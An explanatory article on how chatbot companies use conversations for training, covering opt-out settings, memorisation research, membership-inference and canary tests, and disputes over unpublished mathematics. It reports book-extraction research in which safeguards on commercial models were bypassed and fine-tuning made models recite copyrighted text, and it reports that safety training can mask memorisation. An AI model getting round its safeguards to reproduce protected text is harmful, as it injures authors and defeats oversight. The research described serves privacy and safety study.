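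Existing users saw a pop-up asking whether their chats could be used for training. Anthropic moved the deadline from 28 September to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that date, people on personal plans had to choose before they could continue using Claude. New users choose when they sign up. The terms cover only chats that people start or resume after accepting, so a 2024 chat about a novel is not covered unless the user resumes it. They exclude Claude for Work, Claude for Education, Claude for Government and the API, including access to Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, so fiction apps built on Claude stayed under their existing contracts.

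Anthropic introduced the five-year storage period for users who allow training in the same change, and kept the 30-day period for those who declined. The company said the longer period would support model development and safety work.

Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded it for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms, as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are partly right. The pop-up asked every active user to choose, which made the choice more visible than a menu setting would have, but the default is now to allow training. Under the policy in force since July 2026, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that compares versions of companies' terms, Anthropic may train on inputs and outputs unless the user opts out.

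A writer who had picked Claude because it didn't train on chats kept that protection for past conversations but lost it for new ones, with six weeks' notice. Anthropic's July 2026 policy added that users who upload files are responsible for having the necessary rights and permissions. An agent or editor who uploads a writer's manuscript without asking is therefore at fault under the policy.

### What an opt-out reaches

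OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises that the company will not train on new conversations once a user opts out. A writer who uploaded a novel in January and opted out in March has no such promise about the January upload. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT*, a guide to the setting published in August 2026, found nothing on OpenAI's help pages about text submitted before a user opts out. OpenAI's wording also leaves it unclear how the company treats a chat that began in January and continued in April. It is safer to opt out first and then start a new chat. Deleting the old chat also helps, although a de-identified copy may already exist.

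If a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if that user has opted out of training. A novelist who works through thirty chapters in one long chat and then marks a suggested synonym as unhelpful makes all thirty chapters available for training. Anthropic makes the same exception for Claude. It keeps the whole rated conversation, separates it from the user's ID, and may train on it.

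This exception is easy to miss. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), published on its main website and dated 13 March, has no paragraph about ratings, but the help-centre article with the same title does. Someone who read only the main site would have concluded that opting out kept every new chat out of training.

Safety work is another exception. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the company may still use flagged conversations to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its rules and "advance AI safety research", whatever the user's setting. OpenAI has a narrower exception for Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive cybersecurity work. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, it may use content from Daybreak sessions on personal accounts to improve its models even after an opt-out. This could include a security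 researcher's draft paper about an unpatched flaw, but not a novel drafted in an ordinary chat.

When a user is signed in, ChatGPT's training setting follows the account, so changing it on a laptop also changes it on the phone. People with two accounts have to change it in both. When a user is signed out, the setting applies only to that browser, so a writer who uses ChatGPT on a library computer without signing in has to change it there too.

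Voice mode and Codex each have their own control. The Codex option, "Include environments", governs training on additional context from the places where Codex works. Neither the ChatGPT switch nor a privacy portal request changes that option, so a novelist who uses Codex on a folder of notes and drafts should check it separately.

Some ChatGPT users report finding the training setting back on after an app update or a change of plan. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) collects these complaints from a September thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Several users in the European Union said their setting had stayed off, and OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. The users' reports are unverified recollections, and some people may have changed a different setting or account. Still, checking the setting after changing plans takes seconds.

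Companies have different rules for training on text from connected services. If Claude opens a chapter in Google Drive through a connector, Anthropic does not train on the raw file but may train on passages copied into the conversation. Notebookcheck reports that on ChatGPT's personal plans, OpenAI may train on information from connected apps while the training setting is on.

A chatbot can also send text to a connected service, which then handles it under its own privacy policy. Anthropic says it is not responsible for what such services do. OpenAI's hosting firms and other contractors, by contrast, process data on OpenAI's instructions. A grammar service that a writer connects to a chatbot may therefore be free to use a paragraph in ways that the chatbot company's own contractors are not allowed to.

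A simpler way to keep a draft out of training is to use a temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Claude, because neither company uses these chats to improve its models. A temporary chat loses this protection if the user saves it.

Opting out of training in Google's Gemini means turning off Keep Activity. As IAPP explains, this generally also stops the app from saving chats, which makes it hard to continue a long discussion of a draft on another day.

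### Marcel Bucher's lost chats

ChatGPT once tied its training setting to chat history. Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI later separated the two, so people could opt out of training and keep their conversations. The change came before August 2025, when Marcel Bucher, a professor of plant sciences at the University of Cologne, lost two years of work.

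Bucher paid for ChatGPT Plus and used it every day for emails, grant applications, lectures, exams and revisions to papers. He wrote in *Nature* in January 2026 that he had temporarily switched off what he called the "data consent" option to see whether the model's functions still worked without it. His chats vanished and his project folders were empty. He saw no warning and found no way to undo it. Felton (2026) recounts in *Scientist Loses Two Years Of Work After Clicking The Wrong Button* that Bucher tried other browsers, cleared his cache and reinstalled the app. An AI agent answered his first messages to OpenAI's support, and the human employee who eventually replied also told him the data were permanently gone.

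OpenAI disputed part of this account. Tangermann reports in *Scientist Horrified as ChatGPT Deletes All His Research* that the company confirmed to *Nature* that it cannot recover deleted chats, but said it shows a confirmation prompt before a user permanently deletes one. It advised people to keep their own backups of professional work.

That reply concerns deleting a chat, while Bucher says he was changing a consent option. Felton reports that OpenAI told Bucher that switching off data sharing deletes the history as a privacy measure, but according to OpenAI's current help page, turning off "Improve the model for everyone" neither deletes nor hides saved chats. Bucher may have used a different control, or the product may have behaved differently for his account. The public evidence doesn't settle which. Anyone with valuable drafts in ChatGPT can guard against losing them by exporting their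 data before changing the settings, an option OpenAI offers on all its personal plans.

OpenAI may also have been storing Bucher's missing work when it told him the work was gone. The court order in the New York Times case, which covered Plus accounts, was still in force in August 2025. If it applied to his chats in the usual way, OpenAI was keeping two years of his grant applications for the lawsuit while he could not get them back.

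### De-identification, tested on two drafts

When companies do train on conversations, they offer de-identification as the main safeguard. Anthropic unlinks chats from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, and OpenAI's method is much the same. OpenAI promises to remove personal identifiers only "wherever possible". According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, it released its Privacy Filter for others to use in April 2026, and the tool detects names, addresses, account numbers and private dates.

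To see what this protects, consider a private letter that a woman asks a chatbot to soften:

"Dear Ruth, Martin moved out on 3 March and I have started drinking again. Dr Osei at the Harbour Road clinic thinks I should tell the school."

A good filter would produce something like this:

"Dear [name], [name] moved out on [date] and I have started drinking again. [name] at [address] thinks I should tell the school."

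The second version of the letter, with the names removed, reveals only that someone is drinking and has some connection to a school. It no longer identifies the woman whose secret it was. This protection has limits, since people can often recognise a person from circumstances alone. If the letter also mentioned that she was the only vet on a small island, a filter that looks for names and addresses might miss that sentence, and every islander would know who wrote it. King and colleagues cite reporting on contractors who reviewed Meta's chatbot conversations and routinely saw identifying details. The reporters identified at least one user from the material they were shown. Even so, removing the names makes the letter far less dangerous to its writer.

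Now take a synopsis of an unpublished thriller:

"The lighthouse keeper's daughter confesses to the murder. In the last chapter we learn that she wrote the confession a week before the victim died."

De-identification can remove personal details from a draft and leave its ideas and prose intact. If a filter strips the author's name from the title page and replaces every character's name in the manuscript, the plot twist and the sentences still work. A mathematical proof may contain no personal details, so the de-identified copy would be the same as the original, and a rival could use all of it.

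Removing the name can make matters worse for a novelist or a mathematician, because the name was evidence of who had the idea first and the company's means of finding the draft again. OpenAI promises not to try to re-identify de-identified information unless the law requires it. That promise should reassure the woman who wrote to Ruth, but it rules out the kind of search a mathematician requests when she asks OpenAI whether her proof is in its training data.

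## Whether a model can repeat a draft and whether its author could tell

In April 2026 *The Bookseller*, a British trade magazine, reported that book editors were feeding whole manuscripts into ChatGPT and similar tools to get quick plot summaries and market comparisons. The next day the journalist Bruce Barcott wrote in his newsletter, AI Humanist, that anyone who gives an unpublished novel to a chatbot has "effectively published that novel". He argued that the model stores whatever users type, and that people can extract it and eventually will.

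Whether a court or a publisher would count this as publication is a separate, legal question. This account of how the technology works is probably wrong for most drafts, though each step is partly true.

When Barcott writes "stored," he confuses the company's servers with the model. The servers keep the conversation, but the model changes only if the company trains on it. Consumer defaults allow training, and an opt-out or a business contract should prevent it. Barcott doesn't trust such settings because he thinks technology companies have broken similar promises about child safety on Instagram and about customers' DNA at 23andMe, a genetic-testing firm. That is a fair reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that AI companies train on text they have promised not to use. He also tells readers to switch off the chatbot's memory feature, but that doesn't stop training.

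### What makes a model memorise text

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce particular text from its training data. Training on a paragraph once changes the model's weights slightly, and later training on other text mostly undoes the change. But if the same paragraph appears a hundred times, the changes can add up until the model continues it word for word.

The cleanest measurements come from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which trained a family of models from scratch on data with extra passages planted in it. Each passage appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random, so any difference in recall came from the number of copies. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The largest run had about 60 tokens for every weight, too many for the model to store more than a small part of its training text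 word for word.

The 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller corpus assigned a measurably higher probability to a Wikipedia passage when it had been trained on four copies of it. Its ability to recite such passages differed from that of a model that had never seen them only after about 16 copies. Larger models memorised passages from fewer copies. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, which the researchers call dilution.

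When the researchers planted passages only in the first quarter of training, the finished model did not retain them. When they planted passages only in the last quarter, it retained more than when they spread them evenly. This is a concern for chat users because companies commonly train on conversations during fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage with less other text to dilute a draft and less training afterwards that could make the model lose it.

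An unexpected phrase produces a large prediction error, so a training step on it changes the model's weights more than a step on a cliché does. But a model can easily reproduce formulaic text without having memorized it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) discusses cases in which models completed texts word for word without having seen those exact texts in training. A chatbot's ability to finish an author's standard copyright notice therefore isn't evidence that it has seen the book.

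What the model is trained to predict also matters. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, used a task close to what writers ask of chatbots, turning a rough email into a polished one. The researchers added a random four-digit code to dozens of the emails and trained the model to predict only the polished reply, which always contained the code. In some runs the rough email also contained the code. In others the researchers blanked it out of the rough email, so the model could get it right only by remembering it.

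When the rough email showed the code, the model learned to copy it. After 64 repetitions, it had no measurable memory of the codes once the researchers hid them. When the model had to supply the code itself, it could recite many codes after 16 repetitions. It memorized codes disguised in the rough email, for instance in binary, better than visible codes but not as well as codes it had to supply.

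This partly answers the worry that training on a rewritten chapter pushes the model towards the novelist's prose. Such training probably teaches the model more about rewriting than about the chapter, and training on a spelling correction should teach it even less about the chapter. The protection disappears if the company also trains the model to predict the user's message. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against reading their result as a general privacy guarantee, and a test with a four-digit code is a poor guide to whether a model would memorise a plot. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines personal details that appear only in the input, as they would in a pasted draft, and treats their leakage as a serious and little-studied risk. It analyses several factors, including repetition and the model's capacity.

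### Recovering published books from commercial models

Barcott's belief that people can extract stored text rests on experiments with published books, and for some books he is right.

For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They gave each system the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and compared the output with the real text. To rule out coincidence, they counted only near-identical passages of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

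| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The settings differed between systems, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. They are also a minimum, because the researchers recovered more text when they restarted GPT-4.1 at the beginning of each chapter.

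Most of the runs did much worse, recovering 10% of the book or less, even though the researchers had mainly picked books that an open-weight model was already known to have memorised heavily. Extraction failed at the first step on all four systems for one lesser-known title, Courtney Milan's 2012 romance *The Duchess War*, although it was in Books3, a pirated collection that AI developers have used for training. It also failed at the first step for *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel the researchers included as a control. That novel came out in July 2025, after the companies had finished collecting the models' training data, so the models had no copy to memorise. The same is true of a draft that no company has trained on.

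In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the paper that alarmed Barcott, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 using 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. They gave the models extra training on turning plot summaries into prose, using one author's novels, and then supplied summaries of books left out of this training. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of these books, including single passages of more than 460 words. Extra training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors.

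Barcott writes that the team did this by "fine-tuning their prompts", but they fine-tuned the models. Without this extra training, GPT-4o never matched more than 26 consecutive words of any of the 81 books. An ordinary user can't retrain ChatGPT from the chat window, although OpenAI and Google sell fine-tuning to businesses and developers.

For the 85–90% figure, Liu and colleagues counted a word as recovered if it fell in a matching run of at least five words in any of 100 attempts at each excerpt. In the tests on unrelated authors, the models recovered about 49% of the average book by this measure, but only 5.6% of the recovered words, or roughly 3% of the book, lay in passages of 50 words or more. In Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, an extreme case, long passages made up 69% of the text.

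AI companies, by contrast, have understated how much their models memorise. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from, and Google said much the same. Liu and colleagues found that a chatbot's safety training can hide memorised text without removing it, so a chatbot may have memorised a novel even if it doesn't recite it. They tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta released both before and after such training. By their measure, the raw version reproduced up to 92% of a book, the chatbot version 10–25%, and the chatbot version with extra training 50–80%.

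### A draft seen once

The books in these experiments had been online for years, in pirated copies, quotations, reviews and fan sites. Liu and colleagues found that models reproduced more of a book the more ratings it had on Goodreads, a website for readers (a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match). In *Hubble*, where the researchers controlled the number of copies, the models memorised popular and unpopular books about equally well. Popularity therefore probably matters mostly because popular books are copied more. The only copies of an unpublished thriller are those its author and first readers make.

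Research mostly suggests that a language model is unlikely to memorise a passage word for word after seeing it once in training. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) calls apparent cases of this an "illusion". Its researchers manually checked rare passages that a model with 6.9 billion weights could recite. Either the passages were more common in the training data than a simple search had suggested, or an earlier version of the model could already produce them before training reached them. The researchers also inserted new sequences into the training data once and continued training. They concluded that models with fewer than 6.9 billion weights are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary sequence after seeing it once in ordinary training. A more recent review, *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), finds that word-for-word memorisation takes substantial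 repetition.

Some other evidence suggests that a single copy can affect a model. In *Hubble*, the models trained on the smaller corpus got better at answering several sets of test questions after training on one copy of the questions and answers. Fine-tuning seems even riskier. When Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 10,000 examples, secret codes that the model had seen once, and had to produce itself, left a measurable trace, though it was usually too weak to rank the right code first. None of the single-exposure experiments used a model as large as today's largest commercial ones, and larger models have generally needed fewer copies to memorize text.

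A draft may also appear in the training data more than once. A novelist who pastes chapter three into a new chat after every revision may give the company twenty near-identical versions. Developers commonly delete duplicates before training, which reduces memorisation, but a revised chapter isn't an exact duplicate and might not be removed.

Even if a model had memorised a chapter, someone would still have to extract it. Ahmed and colleagues needed the opening words of each book, and Liu and colleagues needed summaries of its scenes. A stranger has neither for an unpublished novel and no reason to suspect it exists. Those who could try already know part of a draft, such as a former co-author, a rejected collaborator or a rival who heard a conference talk about it. They might have easier ways to get the rest.

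Models can also reproduce text that nobody requested. Liu and colleagues found that their retrained models often produced passages other than the one they had prompted for, and a single excerpt from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different prompts. When models have memorized a book this thoroughly, someone writing a similar scene could receive its sentences without asking for them. The risk looks small for a draft that a model has seen once or twice, though nobody has measured it on a current commercial model. Barcott is right that the risk isn't zero, but it exposes a draft far less than publication, which makes a text available to anyone.

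### Words and ideas

Every figure so far concerns wording, but a scientist or mathematician may care much more about the idea. A model can pass on an idea without repeating a sentence of the draft, and the tests for memorisation would not detect this.

When Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on *A Game of Thrones*, it produced no passage long enough to count as extraction, but it wrote a scene in which Ser Waymar, a knight from the opening chapter, faces pale creatures in a frozen forest while Will looks on. The scene used George R. R. Martin's characters and events but not his sentences. The researchers noticed the same thing in the surplus text from all four systems, but they didn't measure how common it was. GPT-4.1 could have learned the scene from the many summaries of the book online rather than from the novel itself.

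In *Hubble*, a more controlled comparison, researchers trained some models on many paraphrases of invented biographies instead of exact copies, and the models could still supply a person's details in answer to new questions. At high repetition, the larger model trained on paraphrases did this better, given only the person's name, than one trained on exact duplicates. But models that had seen paraphrases of test questions failed to answer the questions themselves. A model can evidently learn a fact separately from its wording, but it doesn't do so reliably.

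A model could repeat a thriller's twist in different words. If enough readers told a chatbot that the lighthouse keeper's daughter wrote her confession a week early, a model trained on those chats might offer the twist to another novelist. The experiments suggest that one description probably wouldn't be enough. If the model did offer the twist, the author would have trouble showing that it came from their draft, because two writers can think of the same twist independently.

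### Membership inference

An author who suspects that a company has trained a model on a draft might try membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text. A model tends to predict text from its training data a little better than similar text it wasn't trained on, so an unusually low error suggests that the draft was in the training data.

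Researchers score these tests by AUC, the chance that a test gives a higher score to a text from the training data than to one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. In *Hubble*, the best test on passages from obscure books scored 0.55 when the model had seen a passage once, 0.62 after four copies and 0.81 after 16. At 64 copies, the tests were almost perfect. The tests work best on the texts that are easiest for a model to recite, and a single draft is not one of these.

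Stronger tests exist, but an author could not run them. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models for comparison. To test one text, they trained many models on random selections of data, some including the text and some not, and checked which group the target model's error resembled. With 128 such models per test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under realistic training conditions. When they trained a small model with two passes over half as much data, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. The texts that were easiest to detect were not the easiest to extract, so failing to extract a draft is weak evidence that it wasn't used.

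The larger difficulty is false alarms. Suppose 10,000 writers test drafts that no company has used, and another 100 test drafts that a company did use. A test that wrongly flags 1% of unused drafts and catches half of the used ones will flag 100 drafts from the first group and 50 from the second, so a flagged draft has a one-in-three chance of having been used. A test with the same false alarm rate that did no better than guessing would also flag 100 unused drafts, but only one used draft.

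In practice, nobody can establish that a test falsely indicates a company trained on a draft only 1% of the time. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this is the fatal flaw. Measuring the error rate requires knowing how the same model would behave if it had trained on everything except the draft. Outsiders don't know what the training data were and can't afford to train the model again.

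Researchers have tried to solve this by running the test on other texts that the model can't have seen. Zhang and colleagues think these comparisons are misleading. Articles written after the model's training ended differ from older ones in topic and style, so the model may predict the older ones more easily even if it wasn't trained on them. Comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts has a similar problem because the final version is usually more polished.

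Publishing a text also makes it harder to tell whether a model was trained on it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have picked Leo Osborne. A model that was never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because the name appears across the rest of the internet. A truly unpublished draft avoids this problem because it has no reviews or fan pages.

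### Canaries

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as sound proof that a model was trained on a text. The first is the extraction of a long, distinctive passage, which would almost never happen by chance. The second is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. However, the method they describe needs software that steers the wording, and in the detection result they cite, 5% of the training text carried the mark. The third is a canary, a random string placed in a text so that its later appearance in a model shows that the text was used.

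Suppose an author draws a six-digit number by lot, say 483920, and types it into the manuscript. There are a million possible numbers, from 000000 to 999999. If the model never trained on the manuscript, it has no reason to prefer the real number to the 999,999 others. The test is to compute how probable the model finds each number in that place in the text and to see where the real one ranks. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced the standard measure, called exposure:

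exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

If the planted number ranks first out of a million, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 19.9 bits, the highest possible score. The rank also limits the false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues show that if the author chose the number at random and the model's training did not depend on that choice, the chance of it ranking in the top k of n candidates is at most k/n.

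| Rank out of a million | Exposure in bits | Chance of ranking that high if the model never saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 1 in 100 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

A string that the model never saw lands in the middle of the ranking on average, which Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, translates into an exposure of about 1 bit. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the expected exposure of such a string as 1.44 bits. The first figure is the exposure of the average rank, while the second is the average of many exposures, which a few high rankings that occur by chance pull up. An author whose string scores 2 or 3 bits has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the model saw it.

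A model may never recite a planted string that has a high exposure score, because the string can rank first among a million unlikely numbers and still be unlikely. The score can also be low even if the company trained on the draft. When Schwarzschild and colleagues moved the same codes from the first fifth of training to the last fifth, without changing the number of repetitions, the median exposure rose from 3.26 to 6.80. Adding other, more frequent canaries to the training data also raised the scores of the measured canaries. If the planted number appears only in the author's message, and the company trains only on replies, the model may never have to learn it.

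### What an author can try with a closed model

The exposure test needs the model's probability for every candidate string. Ahmed and colleagues didn't have these probabilities for the four commercial systems they tested, and someone using a chat window has even less access. Cleaning software may also have removed the canary before training, since a filter that looks for account numbers could easily flag a random six-digit number.

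A cruder test can still satisfy the conditions that Zhang and colleagues set out. Before uploading the thriller anywhere, the author lists 1,000 equally plausible names for the lighthouse, draws one at random for the book and keeps the list offline. After the company releases a new model, the author describes the setting to it in a fresh account, supplies the list and asks it to pick one name. A model that has never trained on the book has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing correctly, even if it tends to pick certain names, because the draw was random. The author has to commit in advance to asking only once, because asking 50 times and reporting the one success raises the chance of a false alarm to about 5%.

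This test will miss most cases of training, so a wrong answer is almost no evidence that the model wasn't trained on the novel. The name may appear hundreds of times in the novel, but after the first few mentions the model can predict it from the preceding pages, and the copying experiment suggests that the model learns little from such repetitions.

The other option is for the author to give the model a few lines from the middle of a chapter and ask it to continue. If the continuation matched the manuscript for fifty or more words of distinctive prose, that would be strong evidence that the model was trained on it. Matching character names or a similar plot turn would be much weaker evidence. The author needs to use an account that has never held the draft, because a chatbot with a memory feature can retrieve text from old conversations. The test also sends another piece of the book to the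 company, so it is best done in a temporary chat.

Barcott predicts that an AI checker will one day flag writers for plagiarising manuscripts they uploaded themselves. That could happen if the checking service keeps earlier submissions and compares new ones with them. A language model is unlikely to do this from its weights alone, because it responds to a text it was trained on once almost exactly as it does to a text it was never trained on.

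If a test did succeed, it would show that the draft had reached the training data, but not how it got there. The author, an agent using a personal account, or a friend who wanted a summary may have uploaded it, or a thief may have posted it online.

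## Disputes over unpublished research entered into AI tools

In the autumn of 2026, three groups of researchers publicly questioned results that AI companies had announced. Each result resembled unpublished work that the researchers had discussed with the company's AI tool. The resemblance could have several explanations. Someone at the company, or one of its AI agents, could have looked up the researchers' chats. The company could have trained a model on them. Or its staff could have only heard a rumour that a result existed and set their own models to work on the problem. The companies' denials make sense only if the reader distinguishes these possibilities.

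### A year of drafts in Codex

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which is called blow-up. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the official problem description permits four kinds of solution, labelled A to D. In C and D, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

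Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, spent almost a year on closely related equations. They described the collaboration as private and said neither employer was involved. They were using Claude and OpenAI's Codex heavily to extend a method developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, Buckmaster wrote that they had put "all our drafts for the whole of this project" into Codex.

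Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they proved blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations. These are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. A week later they had verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematics line by line. They held it back because the AI-generated text was nearly unreadable and they wanted to publish a version people could follow.

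OpenAI started training a new internal model on 28 August. According to OpenAI's announcement, its researchers heard on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, and set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. About 10,000 agents working at once produced a proof of Navier–Stokes blow-up on 5 September, 88 hours after the agents started.

Buckmaster learned of it the next day, in two calls with OpenAI researchers including Sébastien Bubeck. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his and Alpöge's Codex sessions or given it access to them. By his account, the researchers told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. On the night of 7 September, he and Alpöge published their Euler proof. Buckmaster released a four-page statement with it, saying that he did not know whether OpenAI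 had used their data and was not accusing anyone of anything. The two sides also argued over whether an Anthropic employee could be an author of a joint paper. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives both versions of that argument, which nobody outside the calls can check.

### OpenAI's answers compared

OpenAI's strongest denial concerned whether anyone had looked up the pair's work. It announced on 8 September that "the researchers and the agents" had not seen any of that work before its release, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". Read strictly, the denial covers only the people and agents on the project, not other employees such as the reviewers who read ChatGPT conversations for safety or quality, though nothing suggests that any of them passed anything on. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher,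 added that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live access to the web.

On training, the company gave two different answers within two days.

| | Announcement, 8 September | Statement to The New York Times, 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose material | Buckmaster's and Alpöge's | Buckmaster's |
| Which material | De-identified data derived from their use of OpenAI's products | Codex prompts |
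| Period | No limit | The last two months |
| Possible effect | Helped to improve OpenAI's models | Influenced the system in any way, including training |
| OpenAI's judgement | Unlikely, but "we cannot rule out" | Impossible |

Both answers can be true, although the second sounds like a retraction of the first. The two months before 9 September began in early July, so they include the breakthrough of 15 August and everything the pair typed while checking and rewriting the proof. They exclude roughly the first ten months of the project, when the pair worked through the literature, improved a series of preliminary results, and probably settled on the forced version of the problem, a route that Buckmaster said almost nobody else was pursuing. Knowing which approach two specialists consider promising could be nearly as valuable to a rival as their lemmas.

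The sentence OpenAI gave The New York Times doesn't explain the two-month limit. A likely reason is that collecting, filtering and de-identifying chats takes time, so a company may know that nothing typed after a certain date could have reached a model, but know much less about older chats. That would explain OpenAI's confidence about recent prompts, while the doubt it admitted on 8 September would remain for older ones. The second answer also doesn't cover Alpöge's own Codex prompts or any conversations either man had in ChatGPT.

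Buckmaster, however, wrote in a post collected in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) that OpenAI was openly admitting to using training data from after his discovery, since training began on 28 August. That doesn't follow, because the data could be months or years older than the start of training, which is when the company began to adjust the model's weights.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote on X that the company uses feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex, and that every company with a language model does the same. His post doesn't establish whether the pair's drafts were used this way.

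### Whether the pair had opted out

Neither man says in his public account whether he had turned off training. After the announcement, The Next Web noted that it was still unknown which products and plans the two used, whether their data was eligible for training, and whether OpenAI would release its agents' logs.

The type of account matters because OpenAI trains by default on content from personal accounts but not from the API or business workspaces. Buckmaster wrote that he paid for his group's tools from his research funds and had a large bill from OpenAI, which is consistent with either heavy API use or several personal subscriptions. Either man could also have opted out in ChatGPT and missed the separate control for Codex. Because both men worked on the same drafts, one personal account left on the default setting would have been enough to expose the text.

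This is the easiest part of the dispute to settle. OpenAI could check each account's plan and the history of its training setting without reading the mathematics. Buckmaster and Alpöge could also publish this information. If both had opted out of training from the start and never rated a reply, and OpenAI had kept to its terms, the drafts could not have reached the training data.

### What the resemblance between the proofs is worth

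OpenAI argued that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. For the Euler equations, it solved a different problem, with no outside force acting on the fluid. But Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the one Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using, Scientific American reported.

Buckmaster regarded the force itself as a warning sign. He wrote that nobody arrives at that version of the problem in a few days by giving a model the problem statement. OpenAI says it assigned all four official versions to separate groups of agents. This weakens his point, because some agents would have worked on the forced problem regardless of what anyone had heard.

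The method also has an innocent explanation. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa originated it, and OpenAI's paper cites their research. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so one would expect a similar method from a system that had read the same papers.

Comparing OpenAI's proof with material that exists only in the drafts would be more informative. When Alpöge began reading the proof, he thought it looked closer to another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had than to the one they had published. This was a first impression in a joking post, and it could be relevant only if the other proof had been entered into Codex early enough to reach a training set. Shared distinctive errors or unusual notation would be better evidence, because two groups rarely have the same ones by chance.

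### Andreas Thom and the non-sofic group

Buckmaster's question prompted a similar one from Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden. In August OpenAI had announced ten mathematical results from its Astra model, including the first known non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate. OpenAI acknowledged that this result relied heavily on earlier papers by Thom and his colleague Gábor Kun.

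Thom had also been discussing extensions of that work with ChatGPT for months. He was struck by the model's command of techniques that he considered neither the most obvious nor the most promising route to the solution, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), which relays a report in The Verge. He emailed Bubeck and Mark Sellke, another OpenAI researcher, to ask whether the chats had been part of the training data. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes the email.

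He says the reply concerned only direct access to his chats, and Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports that he considers it misleading. As in Buckmaster's call, the question was about training. Someone who knows how these systems work might consider "we didn't look at your chats" complete and honest, because training doesn't involve anyone reading them. But a mathematician worried about priority wants to know whether the model learned from the chats, and the reply doesn't answer that.

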